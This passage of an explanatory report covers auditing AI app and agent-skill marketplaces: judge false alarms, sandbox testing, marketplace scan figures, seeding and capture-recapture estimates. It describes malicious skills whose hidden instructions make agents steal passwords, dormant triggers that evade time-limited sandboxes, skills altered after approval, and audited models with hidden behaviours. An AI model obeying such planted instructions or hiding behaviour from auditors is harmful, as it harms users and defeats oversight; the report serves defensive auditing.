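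If the platform removed every app with a flagged reply, the judge with a 1% false alarm rate would cause it to remove about 9,600 sound apps. Having people check the flags first is affordable. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that five minutes of a British moderator's time costs about $1.25, so 10,000 checks at five minutes each would take 833 hours and cost about $12,500. But the moderators would be looking for one real failure among 10,000 false alarms, and could easily miss it. If they wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 1,000, the platform would still remove about ten sound apps.

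### What a second check can do

The auditor can reduce false alarms by testing each flag again before a person looks at it. The table shows the effect of three checks, assuming that every judge has a 1% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate.

| Check on each flagged reply | False alarms left | Chance of missing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10% |
| Second judge, independent errors | 100 | 19% |
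| Second judge, error correlation of 0.56 | 5,600 | 14% |
| Comparison with the base model | about 7,100 | 11% if the builder added the fault, 91% if the base model shares it |
| One repeat, independent judging errors | 100 | 19% for the shopping adviser, 84% for the fitness coach, 99.9% for the recipe converter |

An auditor can add a second judge and keep a flag only when both judges agree. If their mistakes are independent, the second judge removes 99% of the false alarms but also rejects 10% of the real failures that the first judge found. It needs to read only the 10,000 flagged replies, so this check takes little extra work.

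Judges tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 could pick the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a set of safety questions, the correlation was 0.60.

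If that 0.56 correlation applied to false alarms, about 5,600 of the 10,000 would remain after a second judge checked them. This estimate is rough, because these judges erred more than 1% of the time and on a different task. If the factor of 7.7 applied instead, about 770 would remain. Both estimates are well above the 100 that the auditor might expect.

Less capable judges can help because they make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. At that level, about 800 false alarms would remain. However, the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so the assumed 1% false alarm rate would be too low for them.

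Adding judges has limited value. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never all be wrong together. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges that labelled products for online shops provided about 2.6 independent votes. Judges from different model families shared fewer errors there than judges from the same family. Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among leading models, so choosing judges from two companies may not be enough to avoid shared errors.

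**Comparison with the base model.** The auditor can send each flagged message to the plain base model and keep the flag only if the judge passes the base model's reply. This should remove false alarms caused by the topic, since the judge would probably flag both replies. Srivastav and colleagues note that auditors of deployed models have no clear standard for what a reply without manipulation would look like. The base model's reply can also serve as a rough standard.

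*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) similarly compared assistants with and without a memory of past conversations. The judge wrongly flagged 112 replies from assistants with memory. Counting only cases where the reply without memory was acceptable reduced these false alarms to 80 and still caught all 81 real cases. The same proportion would leave about 7,100 of the 10,000 false alarms in the running example. This improvement is modest, but the result might differ when comparing custom apps with their base models.

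This check keeps most failures that the builder added. For example, the base model is unlikely to favour the builder's baby monitors. But the check discards most failures that the base model shares, such as the maths tutor's tendency to give way. In the audit by Rodriguez and colleagues, it would have discarded about nine in ten of the failing apps. A platform should therefore test the base model separately and not treat a discarded flag as a sign that the app is safe. An outside auditor may also not know which version of the model an app uses.

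The auditor can run a repeat test by sending the same message to the app again and keeping the flag only if the judge also flags the new reply. This leaves about 100 false alarms if the judge's mistakes depend on chance details of the reply's wording. But if the mistakes depend on the topic, as many did in *SARSteer*, most of the false alarms will recur.

The chance that a repeat will miss a real failure depends on the elicitation probability. One repeat will usually confirm the shopping adviser's fault, but usually not the fitness coach's and hardly ever the recipe converter's. Srivastav and colleagues also found that manipulation by real models could appear in one run and not the next, so a clean repeat is weak evidence that the first flag was wrong.

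The auditor can repeat each flagged message ten times and keep the flag if the judge objects to at least one of the new replies. This cuts the chance of missing the coach's failure from 84% to about 22%. The repeats take 100,000 more conversations, a tenth of the original budget, and leave about 960 false alarms even if the judge's errors are independent. For the recipe converter, ten repeats would still miss more than 99% of failures. The auditor would do better to have a person check the original reply.

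Better test inputs ease the problem before judging begins. With the screen and the directed tests from the earlier calculations, about 51,000 conversations would contain about 40 failures. A judge with a 1% false alarm rate would flag 36 of these and about 500 good replies, so one flag in 15 would be correct. Requiring a second judge with independent errors to agree would leave about 32 failures and five false alarms. Even if the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.56, about 34 failures and fewer than 300 false alarms would remain, and one person could check them all in about 27 hours.

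## What do an app's files and its live traffic reveal that test conversations do not?

An app's files can reveal a trigger that no test conversation contained. If the shopping adviser's instructions include a rule about baby monitors, an auditor who reads them can find it immediately, whereas random testing would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of exposing it. Live traffic helps because ordinary users supply triggers that no auditor thought of. But a rule that the builder keeps on a private server won't appear in the files, and live traffic reveals a failure only after it has reached a user.

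### Reading the files

An auditor should read an app's written instructions at least as carefully as its code. *Do Not Mention This to the User* lists 632 vulnerabilities in its 157 confirmed malicious skills, with 84.2% of the vulnerabilities in SKILL.md files and 8.5% in scripts. The researchers searched the scripts for known patterns, such as code that collects passwords. Malicious instructions can be worded in almost any way, so they also had a language model, GPT-5.2, read the prose.

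They found features that the public description didn't disclose in 115 of the 157 skills, and about 18% of these hidden features were conditional triggers. An auditor can look for such triggers directly by having a model list every instruction that applies only to certain topics, users or dates, then checking whether the app's stated purpose explains each one. For example, a shopping adviser has no obvious reason to treat baby monitors differently from toasters. Once the auditor knows the rule, a single test conversation can confirm the failure.

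A skill's name and the length of its instructions are poor guides to whether it needs reading. One malicious skill was named "math-calculator", and instruction length had almost no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities.

Having a model read every app is affordable. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) paid just under one US cent per skill to have a model compare the skill with the software project it came from. At that price, checking all 100,000 apps in the running example would cost about $970, less than judging one million test replies.

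Reading an app's files works less well for the other faults. A reader can see the fitness coach's instruction never to send clients elsewhere, but it doesn't mention chest pain, so the reader has to imagine when it would be dangerous. The recipe converter's errors and the maths tutor's habit of giving way don't come from any written rule. If the adviser's rule is in code on the builder's server, the platform can read only the tool's description, and somebody would still have to ask the adviser about baby monitors to find the fault.

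An auditor should also check the outside pages, packages and code repositories that an app links to. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that depended on seven abandoned repositories. A stranger could have registered the repositories' names and replaced the skills with anything, so the researchers reserved the account names to prevent this. Half of the affected skills with download figures had 25 downloads or fewer, but one had 2,032. A working link is only weak evidence of safety, since it doesn't show who controls the page or whether its content will change.

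### Running a package in isolation

Disguised packages often pass static scanners, which examine files without running them. An auditor can instead run a package in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains nothing of value, and record what the package does.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* reports a test of the 4,287 skills that its file scan had flagged. The researchers ran each skill in its own sandbox containing fake passwords and keys, invoked it three to five times with different inputs, and recorded its network connections and changes to files. If a skill sent a fake password to an outside address, that showed it was stealing credentials. The test found suspicious behaviour in 762 skills, and two reviewers confirmed 157 of them as malicious. Most of the others were legitimate tools, such as programs for security testing.

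Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, and this limit seems to have mattered a lot. Reviewers examined 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed skills and found that 93.2% contained dormant triggers that hadn't activated in that time. Another 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions. A dormant trigger doesn't prove malice, but if the same proportion held for all 4,130, about 3,850 skills would have conditional behaviour that never ran in the sandbox. Running a package therefore has the same weakness as a test conversation, because the trigger has to occur during the test.

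Longer runs with a capable agent do better. *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) describes a tool that runs a skill with an ordinary AI agent and tracks what happens to sensitive data. The tool detected about 97% of synthetic attacks and 87% of real malicious skills, and wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless skills in the synthetic benchmark.

The 2% false-alarm rate comes from three false alarms in 150 tests, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 5.7%. The 87% detection rate leaves out 81 of the 703 real malicious skills because the researchers couldn't reproduce their effects in the sandbox. If the tool had missed all 81, its detection rate would have been about 77%.

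In most of the misses, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was nothing to detect. In others, the skill needed an account or an outside server that the sandbox lacked, and a few runs reached the 15-minute time limit.

If all 100 defective apps in the running example were malicious packages of this kind, the tool would catch about 87 of them and raise about 2,000 false alarms. Roughly one flag in 24 would be correct. At 153 seconds per skill, scanning the whole marketplace would take one machine 177 days, or 100 machines less than two days.

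But the tool checks for stolen data and unauthorised changes to files. A biased recommendation involves neither, so the tool would pass the shopping adviser even if somebody asked about baby monitors during the test.

### What scans of skill marketplaces have found

Security companies began to report large numbers of malicious skills in early 2026. On 2 February, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal announced in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) that it had detected hundreds of them for the agent OpenClaw. One account had published more than 300, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. Three days later, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) described five techniques, including hidden changes to what an agent does the next time it starts, which a test confined to one session could miss. VirusTotal's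 *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) notes that the third part of the series covered 35,878 skills.

In *ClawHavoc* (2026), the security company Koi reports its scans of the ClawHub marketplace. Koi first found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. By 16 February, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count had risen to 824. The security company ESET ran the largest scan, and its figures appear in Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

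| Source | Skills examined | Flagged | Found malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 4,287 (4.4%) | 157 (0.16%) |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | Reviewers checked a sample of the flags | 82 (0.06%) |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 3,984 | 13.4% with a critical flaw | 76 payloads (1.9%) |
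| Koi | Over 10,700 | Not separate | 824 (about 8%) |
| Expert Insights, on ESET | About 900,000 | About 25,000 (2.8%) | Over 3,000 (0.3%) |

The share of malicious skills differs more than a hundredfold between the second and fourth rows. This is partly because the marketplaces and dates differ, since Koi was scanning ClawHub during a large campaign. Definitions also differ: the second row counts only the 82 skills that hid their purpose, and excludes security research tools and skills openly described as malicious.

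Scans also miss malicious skills that have already been removed. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of 31,132 skills, warns that platforms and users probably remove malicious skills more often than others once they find them. A marketplace with a low rate of malicious skills may therefore have few attackers, or it may remove their skills quickly.

Scanners also disagree about the same skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the registry skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five. Across the two marketplaces where the researchers compared scanners, individual scanners flagged between 3.79% and 41.93% of skills. If a platform removed every flagged skill, the number removed could therefore vary widely with its choice of scanner.

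Most of these flags are probably false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 skills that two scanners had flagged and had a model check whether each fitted the project it came from. Only 15, or 0.52% of the flagged skills, still looked suspicious. However, an attacker could pass this check by writing a harmless-looking project to match a malicious skill. Two reviewers judged all 18 projects they examined to be benign, but with so small a sample, up to 15% could still be malicious.

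Many of the remaining problems are careless mistakes. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed 81.1% of the problems it classified in one registry to developers' oversights and 18.9% to hostile intent. It placed 2,490 skills, 5.0% of the registry, in its highest-risk group.

Unlike the earlier studies, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, ran skills whether or not a scan had flagged them. They inspected 6,309 listings and rated about one in twenty suspicious or malicious. Reviewers then read 140 randomly chosen benign-rated listings in full and found no threats. By the rule of three, up to about 2.1% of the listings that the scan rated benign could still be threats.

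None of these figures estimates the prevalence of rare conversational failures. The scans look mainly for stolen data, hostile code and instructions that subvert the agent, so they could find few problems in a marketplace full of biased shopping advisers and careless fitness coaches.

### Why approval expires

A platform's approval applies to the app as it was on the day of the check. Afterwards, the builder can change the app, somebody can change a page it links to, and the platform can change the base model.

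In June 2026, a security company demonstrated the risk from linked content by getting a harmless skill approved and then changing the content at its link. The company says it reached 26,000 agents, according to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026). *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) cautions that the company sells security products.

A real attack on skills.sh followed a similar pattern. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how an attacker copied the skills of a legitimate tool and listed them under a similar name. By 5 July the copies had begun to gain installs and were still harmless. On 11 July the attacker added instructions that made agents run a program to steal passwords and keys.

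Vercel, the company behind skills.sh, removed the skills on 2 August, within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report but 22 days after the change. By then the registry had counted more than 1.7 million installs of these skills, including repeat installs by the same users, and nobody knows how many people the attack affected. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that users who had installed a skill still had to delete it themselves.

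The new instructions were in a setup guide that agents were meant to open only when they needed to install or start the tool. Conversations about other tasks could therefore have gone well even after 11 July. An auditor who compared the files with the earlier version would have seen the change without knowing when it took effect.

Whether a platform can make that comparison depends on how it distributes apps. Holzbauer and colleagues found that skills.sh downloaded skills directly from the builder's repository, so a builder could change a listed skill without resubmitting it. ClawHub distributes its own copies. According to the technology magazine PCQuest, it also computes a hash of each upload, a short fingerprint that changes when the files change. A platform can require a new check whenever the hash changes, but the hash doesn't cover linked pages or the builder's server, which can change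 while the package stays the same.

A change of base model can make every app's approval out of date on the same day. The platform can't repeat a million conversations overnight, so it makes sense to test the new model for known faults first, and then test the most popular apps.

### How the audit interval affects exposure

The longer a platform waits between audits, the longer a new defect can harm users. Suppose it audits an app every *T* days, and each audit has a probability *d* of catching the defect. If the defect appears at a random time, the next audit is *T*/2 days away on average. Every audit that misses it adds another *T* days, and if the audits are independent, (1 − *d*)/*d* of them miss it on average before one succeeds. The average time that the defect stays live is therefore

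*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *d*)/*d* = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

For the random conversations in the table, the defect is a failure that occurs once in a thousand ordinary conversations.

| Audit of one app | *d* | Average time live |
|---|---|---|
| Daily scan that always recognises the defect | 1 | Half a day |
| Ten directed tests every 30 days, each with a 1 in 20 hit rate | 0.40 | 60 days |
| 250 random conversations a month | 0.22 | 122 days |
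| 3,000 random conversations once a year | 0.95 | 202 days |
| Ten random conversations every 30 days | 0.01 | About 8 years |

The audits in the third and fourth rows use the same number of conversations a year. A single annual audit is much more likely to catch the defect than a single monthly audit, but the monthly audits catch it 80 days sooner on average. An auditor with a fixed number of random conversations should therefore spread them over the year, unless each audit has a large setup cost.

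The formula assumes that an audit can succeed where the last one failed, which is reasonable if each audit uses new conversations. But a scanner that passes a package today will probably pass it again tomorrow, unless somebody updates the scanner or its list of known threats. The same is true of a fixed set of prompts that doesn't mention baby monitors.

ClawHub scans skills when builders upload them and rescans all active skills every day, according to The Decoder. It approves harmless ones automatically, puts warnings on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. PCQuest reports that builders can appeal if they think a verdict is wrong.

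Even a daily scan can come too late for a popular app. On the day the attacker changed the skills on skills.sh, the registry's 24-hour list showed about 46,600 installs across six of them. At that pace, a daily scan that always recognised the attack would have found it after about 23,000 installs on average. Checking each change before it goes live would avoid this delay.

### Monitoring live conversations

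A platform can also have a judge read an app's real conversations. The users then supply the triggers, and the platform doesn't have to guess them. If the app fails with probability *p* in each conversation and the judge recognises a share *s* of the failures, the chance that the judge flags at least one failure in *m* conversations is

1 − (1 − *sp*)ᵐ

The table assumes that *p* is 0.001 and the judge recognises 60% of failures.

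| Conversations a month | Chance of flagging a failure within a month | Time for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | About 4 years |
| 1,000 | 45% | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 15 days |
| 50,000 | Over 99.9% | 3 days |

For an app with 10,000 monthly conversations, this monitoring is as good as 6,000 random tests a month with a perfect judge, while the running example's budget allows only ten tests per app. But most custom GPTs have had 100 conversations or fewer in total, so monitoring protects users of a few popular apps much better than everyone else. The platform can partly make up for this by combining traffic from identical copies. If 100 copies of a skill each have 100 conversations a month, the chance of a flag is again 99.8%.

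The table assumes that the judge has the same 60% chance of recognising every failure. If the judge instead recognises every failure in 60% of defective apps and none in the other 40%, the chance of a flag cannot exceed 60%, however much traffic there is. The second case is more realistic for the shopping adviser, because its failures all look alike.

False alarms can also hide a defective app. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of good conversations, a sound app with 10,000 conversations a month will get about 100 flags, and a defective one about 106. The monthly count varies by about ten from chance alone, so the platform can't tell the two apps apart by counting flags, and somebody has to read the flagged conversations. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the sound app would get about one flag and the defective app about seven, which is a much clearer difference.

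Live traffic can also reveal patterns that no single reply shows. If the shopping adviser has 50,000 conversations a month, about 50 will concern baby monitors, and it will recommend the same brand in all 50. A platform that grouped recommendations by product could notice this.

Monitoring can't prevent the first failure. If a judge has a 60% chance of recognising each failure, independently of the others, an average of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, users will have had a bad conversation by the first correct flag. This average is the same for popular and unpopular apps, but an unpopular app takes far longer to reach it. If the platform then takes a week to act on the flag, an app with 10,000 conversations a month will fail about two more times. A couple of biased recommendations may be tolerable, but even one client who keeps running through chest pain may die.

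### User reports and privacy

Users sometimes report failures that a judge misses, but they have to notice them and have a reason to complain. A customer quoted the wrong price from an outdated list will probably find out at the checkout. The shopping adviser's customers don't know that it treats other products more fairly, and the pupil whose chemistry tutor writes his lab report has no reason to complain.

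If one in 100 affected users reports the problem, an app with 10,000 conversations a month and a failure rate of one in a thousand has only about a 10% chance of receiving any report within a month. A platform should therefore treat even one credible report as a reason for directed tests. *Do Not Mention This to the User* points out that marketplace operators can also compare user reports with download logs and an author's history, which outside researchers generally can't see.

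Privacy limits what a platform can monitor. People tell AI fitness coaches and companion chatbots about their health and relationships, and may not expect strangers to read this. The platform can have an automated judge screen every conversation and show human reviewers only the ones it flags. But if an app has 10,000 conversations a month and the judge has a 1% false alarm rate, reviewers would still read about 100 conversations a month in which the app did nothing wrong. Lowering the false alarm rate protects users' privacy and saves reviewers work.

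Some marketplaces don't receive the conversations. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, so ClawHub can scan a skill's files but can't count on seeing how the skill behaves in use. Security software on the user's computer could fill part of this gap, but it faces similar privacy limits. VirusTotal (2026) describes a plugin for agents that automatically uploads compiled programs for analysis but never scripts or text files. This protects users' private documents, but most of the vulnerabilities in malicious skills appeared in the kinds of files it excludes.

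### Limiting what a missed failure can do

Permission limits reduce harm even if nobody finds the trigger. If a recipe converter can't read private files or connect to the internet, it can't steal a password, whatever the user types.

Skills seldom have such limits. Unit 42 explains that a skill runs with the agent's own permissions, so a malicious skill can use the user's files and logged-in accounts. Pandey and colleagues found signs that about half of the listings they inspected could run system commands, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could access passwords or other credentials. Most of these skills were not malicious, but a fault in any of them could do more damage than a bad reply.

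Builders can list tools in a skill's header, but the list grants permission to use those tools and doesn't limit the skill to them. In at least one major agent, the skill can use the listed tools without a confirmation prompt, and all other tools remain available. Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header, only 770 declared any tools, and 59% of those understated what the package could do.

The platform or the agent therefore has to enforce the limits itself. For example, it could block network access except to approved sites, and ask the user before an app sends an email or spends money. The limits should depend on what the app needs, so a recipe converter should not have access to passwords. But strict limits make an agent less useful. The Decoder notes that a tightly controlled environment is the opposite of what OpenClaw is designed for.

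Restricting an app's permissions does little to prevent bad advice, because the fitness coach can cause harm with words alone. A platform can limit that harm by releasing each new version of an app to a small share of its users first. If it monitors 5,000 conversations before the full release, the judge from the earlier example has a 95% chance of flagging a failure that occurs once in a thousand conversations. On average, at most about five users would have had a bad conversation by then. For an app with 50,000 conversations a month, an immediate full release would cause about 50 failures in the first month if nobody noticed the fault.

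## How can a platform measure what its audit misses?

An audit that holds ten random conversations with every app would miss about 99.3% of the defective apps in the running example, allowing for mistakes by the judge and the reviewers. That figure depends on an assumed failure rate, and a real platform doesn't know the true rate. To estimate its miss rate, the platform can plant defective apps of its own, compare two audits of the same marketplace, or re-test some of the apps that passed.

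### The chain of detection

An audit catches a defective app only if it selects the app, the app misbehaves during a test, the judge recognises the misbehaviour and a reviewer confirms the finding. The detection power is the product of the four probabilities:

P(selected) × P(fails in a test) × P(recognised) × P(confirmed)

With ten random conversations for every app, 80% recognition and 90% confirmation, this is 1 × 0.00996 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.7%. The table compares some ways to improve on it.

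| Audit | Selected | Fails in a test | Recognised | Confirmed | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random conversations per app | 100% | 1.0% | 80% | 90% | 0.7% |
| The same, with a perfect judge | 100% | 1.0% | 100% | 90% | 0.9% |
| The same, with perfect confirmation | 100% | 1.0% | 80% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Twenty random conversations per app | 100% | 2.0% | 80% | 90% | 1.4% |
| A screen, then 197 random conversations per flagged app | 80% | 18% | 80% | 90% | 10% |
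| Ten directed tests per app, each with a 1 in 20 hit rate | 100% | 40% | 80% | 90% | 29% |

Doubling any one of the four probabilities doubles the detection power, and the smallest has the most room for improvement. A perfect judge would raise the power by only a quarter, whereas better test inputs could raise it up to a hundredfold, so the platform should start with the inputs. With directed tests in place, a perfect judge would catch about seven more of the 100 defective apps, which may be worth paying for.

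Each stage's probability has to describe the apps that reach that stage. Suppose half the defective apps have a familiar kind of fault. The tests expose 80% of these and none of the others, so they expose 40% overall. The judge recognises 60% of familiar faults and would recognise all unfamiliar ones, an average of 80%. Multiplying 40% by 80% gives 32%, but the judge sees only familiar faults, so the true figure before confirmation is 60% of 40%, or 24%.

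### Planting defective apps

A platform can measure its audit's catch rate directly by seeding, which means submitting test apps with known defects and counting how many the audit catches. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded apps, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 370 seeded apps. Software security teams do something similar. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes planting vulnerabilities in a program to see how many the testers find.

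Seeding can also show at which stage an audit misses defective apps, because the platform knows each seed's trigger and can look for it in the test logs. Suppose the audit tested all 50 seeds, 36 of them misbehaved during testing, the judge flagged 33 and reviewers confirmed 30. Then the tests never triggered the failure in 14 of the 20 missed seeds, and a better judge would have caught at most three of the others.

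The reviewers mustn't know which apps are seeds, or they may check those more carefully. The platform should also confirm beforehand that each seed fails as often as intended, and withdraw it before ordinary users can open it.

Fifty seeded defects are too few to measure a very low catch rate precisely. If the true rate were 0.7%, the audit would catch none of them about 70% of the time. But if it caught none, the platform could still conclude with 95% confidence that the audit catches fewer than 6% of defects like these.

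### The voice-app certification study

Outsiders have seeded two app marketplaces with rule-breaking apps. For *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020) submitted 615 voice apps designed to break the content or privacy rules of Amazon's Alexa or Google Assistant. Five security researchers had confirmed that each app broke a rule.

| Platform and type of app | Submitted | Eventually approved |
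|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Amazon, for children | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google, for children | 180 | 44 (24%) |

Amazon approved 193 of the 234 seeded apps on first submission and the other 41 after the researchers changed and resubmitted them. Its first review therefore stopped about 18% of the seeds. Nine of those rejections cited interface problems, so Amazon stopped about 14% for breaking its privacy rules. A platform that runs its own seeding trial should check the reason for each rejection, because a reviewer who rejects a seed over its layout hasn't found the planted defect.

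The reviewers normally checked fewer than three replies from each app, which is too few to have much chance of exposing a rare failure. They were also inconsistent, and sometimes approved an unchanged app that they had earlier rejected. This inconsistency helps builders who resubmit a defective app. If each review has an independent 60% chance of catching the defect, a builder who can submit the app three times has a 78% chance of getting it approved.

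The trade article *Researchers Snuck 234 Policy-Flouting Alexa Skills Past Amazon* objects that Amazon also checks apps after publication, especially those for children. Cheng and colleagues removed the prohibited content once an app was approved, so later checks could not have found it. Their results therefore measure only the review before listing. Amazon told them it had since added checks.

Both companies also reviewed apps whose code ran on the builder's own server, where reviewers couldn't read it and the builder could change it after approval. Plugins with a remote server still have this problem. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) argues that this kind of architecture had made certification seem intractable.

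### Why seeds can be easier to catch than real defects

A seed contains only a trigger its author thought of. If the seed writers think like the test writers, the audit will catch most of the seeds and still miss the shopping adviser.

In software testing, for example, *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) tested eight fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program altered inputs until it crashes. The fuzzers ran on 20 programs with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. In 16 of those programs, they together found 828 of the 978 planted bugs, or 85%. The programs also contained 50 known bugs that their developers had introduced by accident, and the fuzzers found none.

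Bundt and colleagues think the location of the bugs may explain the difference. Most of the planted bugs were close to the code that a program runs on ordinary inputs, whereas the accidental ones were further away. Newer planting methods produced bugs that were harder to find, but still easier than the accidental ones. The gap may be smaller in app audits, but a seeded catch rate of 85% doesn't rule out a large one.

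How the seeds are made also affects the result. In the *AuditBench* experiments, an auditing agent with its best tool identified the hidden behaviour in 58.0% of runs overall, but in 86.6% of runs on one group of models that had learned it from invented documents. The ranking of methods also depended on the seeds. Reports from the auditing tool Petri raised the agent's success from 17 of 64 runs to 41 on models that deferred too readily to users, but reduced it from 60 to 37 on models with a hidden concern for animal welfare.

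As a partial remedy, the platform can commission seeds from several independent authors who don't know how the audit works, and report the catch rate for each author. Some authors could hide a rule in written instructions, others write careless configurations, and others put a condition in server code. Suppose five authors write ten seeds each, and the audit catches 10, 9, 6, 4 and 1 of them. The total is still 30 of 50, but the result for a sixth author is very hard to predict. An interval that treats the five authors, rather than the 50 seeds, as the sample runs from about 14% to 100%.

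Real defects revealed by user complaints also make useful seeds, because nobody had to imagine them, but they leave out every defect that nobody noticed. Bundt and colleagues similarly point out that known bugs can favour methods like those that found them. The platform should also keep some seeds for measurement only. If engineers improve the audit until it catches a certain set of seeds, its success on that set is weak evidence that it catches other defects.

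### Comparing two audits of the same marketplace

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two independent searches to estimate how many defective apps exist. Ecologists developed it to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to count cases of a disease that no single register records completely.

Suppose one method finds 40 defective apps and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The second method caught 12 of the first method's 40, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all defective apps, its 30 finds imply a total of 100. In general, if the methods find *n*₁ and *n*₂ apps and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

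*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

The two methods found 58 different apps between them, so about 42 remain unseen.

The estimate is imprecise because the overlap is so small. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses an adjusted formula for small overlaps, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1. Here it gives about 97 defective apps, with a 95% interval of roughly 65 to 129, so the number unseen could be between 7 and 71.

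The method also assumes that the set of defective apps stays the same throughout both searches, that the auditor matches the two lists correctly, that the searches are independent, and that each search is equally likely to catch any defective app. A platform can meet the first two conditions fairly well by auditing saved copies of the apps. It should also confirm each finding before counting it. If ten of the first method's 40 finds were false alarms, the corrected estimate would be 75.

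The other two conditions are much harder to meet, because some defects are hard for every method to catch. Suppose there are 100 defective apps, half of them easy to catch and half hard. The first method catches 60% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, and the second catches 50% and 10%. They still find 40 and 30 apps, but the expected overlap rises from 12 to 16, because both find mostly easy ones. The estimate therefore falls to 75, below the true number of 100.

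A complete blind spot is worse because it leaves no sign in the data. Suppose there are 200 defective apps, and 100 of them are undetectable by either method because the trigger is in a server's code. If the methods independently catch 40% and 30% of the rest, they will again find 40 and 30 apps, with 12 in common. The estimate will be 100, the same as if the undetectable apps didn't exist.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that software inspections also don't fully meet the assumptions of capture-recapture, which leads to underestimates of the faults that remain. They proposed a correction based partly on past experience, and it improved the estimates in their experiment. A platform could develop a similar correction from seeds or from defects that surfaced later, but it would need enough of them.

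*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that positive dependence between two sources makes the estimate too low and negative dependence makes it too high. For example, a scan for suspicious instructions and a conversational test for inherited faults might find almost entirely different apps. If both found three of the same apps instead of 12, the estimate would be 400.

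Adding a third method allows some checks for dependence but may still leave the total uncertain. In *Recapture or Precapture?* (2014), Jones, Hickman and colleagues examined three official lists of people in England with serious drug problems. The lists contained 192,551 people, and four statistical models that each fitted the data perfectly gave estimated totals from 288,000 to 927,000. This was partly because the services referred people to one another, so a person on two lists had not always been found twice independently. The same problem would arise if one audit team gave its list of suspect apps to another.

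*Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* also uses Chao's lower-bound estimator, which is less sensitive to dependence. With an overlap of 12, the estimate is about 102 defective apps, and it would be the same if there were another 100 defective apps that neither method could detect. A platform whose methods share blind spots should therefore treat either estimate as a minimum.

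Capture–recapture also needs methods that catch a reasonable share of defects. In the running example, two rounds of ten random conversations per app would each expose about one defective app, and almost never the same one.

### Correcting the number of flagged apps

Neither the share of apps that an audit flags nor the share it passes shows how many are defective, because it flags some sound apps and passes some defective ones. The Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects for both errors. It uses the audit's sensitivity, *Se*, the share of defective apps that it flags, and its specificity, *Sp*, the share of sound apps that it passes. If π is the prevalence of defective apps, the flagged share is

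*F* = *Se* × π + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (*F* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Suppose an audit with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 2% of apps. The estimated prevalence is (0.02 − 0.01)/0.79, or about 1.3%. In a marketplace of 100,000 apps, about 1,010 of the 2,000 flags are correct and 990 are false alarms, and the audit has missed about 250 defective apps.

If the audit flags only 0.9% of apps, the formula estimates that −0.13% of apps misbehave, which is impossible. Even if no apps misbehaved, an audit with 99% specificity should still flag 1% of them by mistake. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that such a result can mean the assumed accuracy is wrong or was estimated from a validation sample unlike the population under study.

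With few apps, chance can also produce a negative estimate. In an audit of 1,000 apps, getting nine flags when at least ten were expected is unremarkable. In an audit of 100,000, getting 900 when at least 1,000 were expected is a gap of about three standard deviations, so the specificity is probably higher than 99%. If it were 99.5%, the same number of flags would imply a prevalence of 0.5%. A negative estimate is therefore no evidence that the marketplace is free of defective apps.

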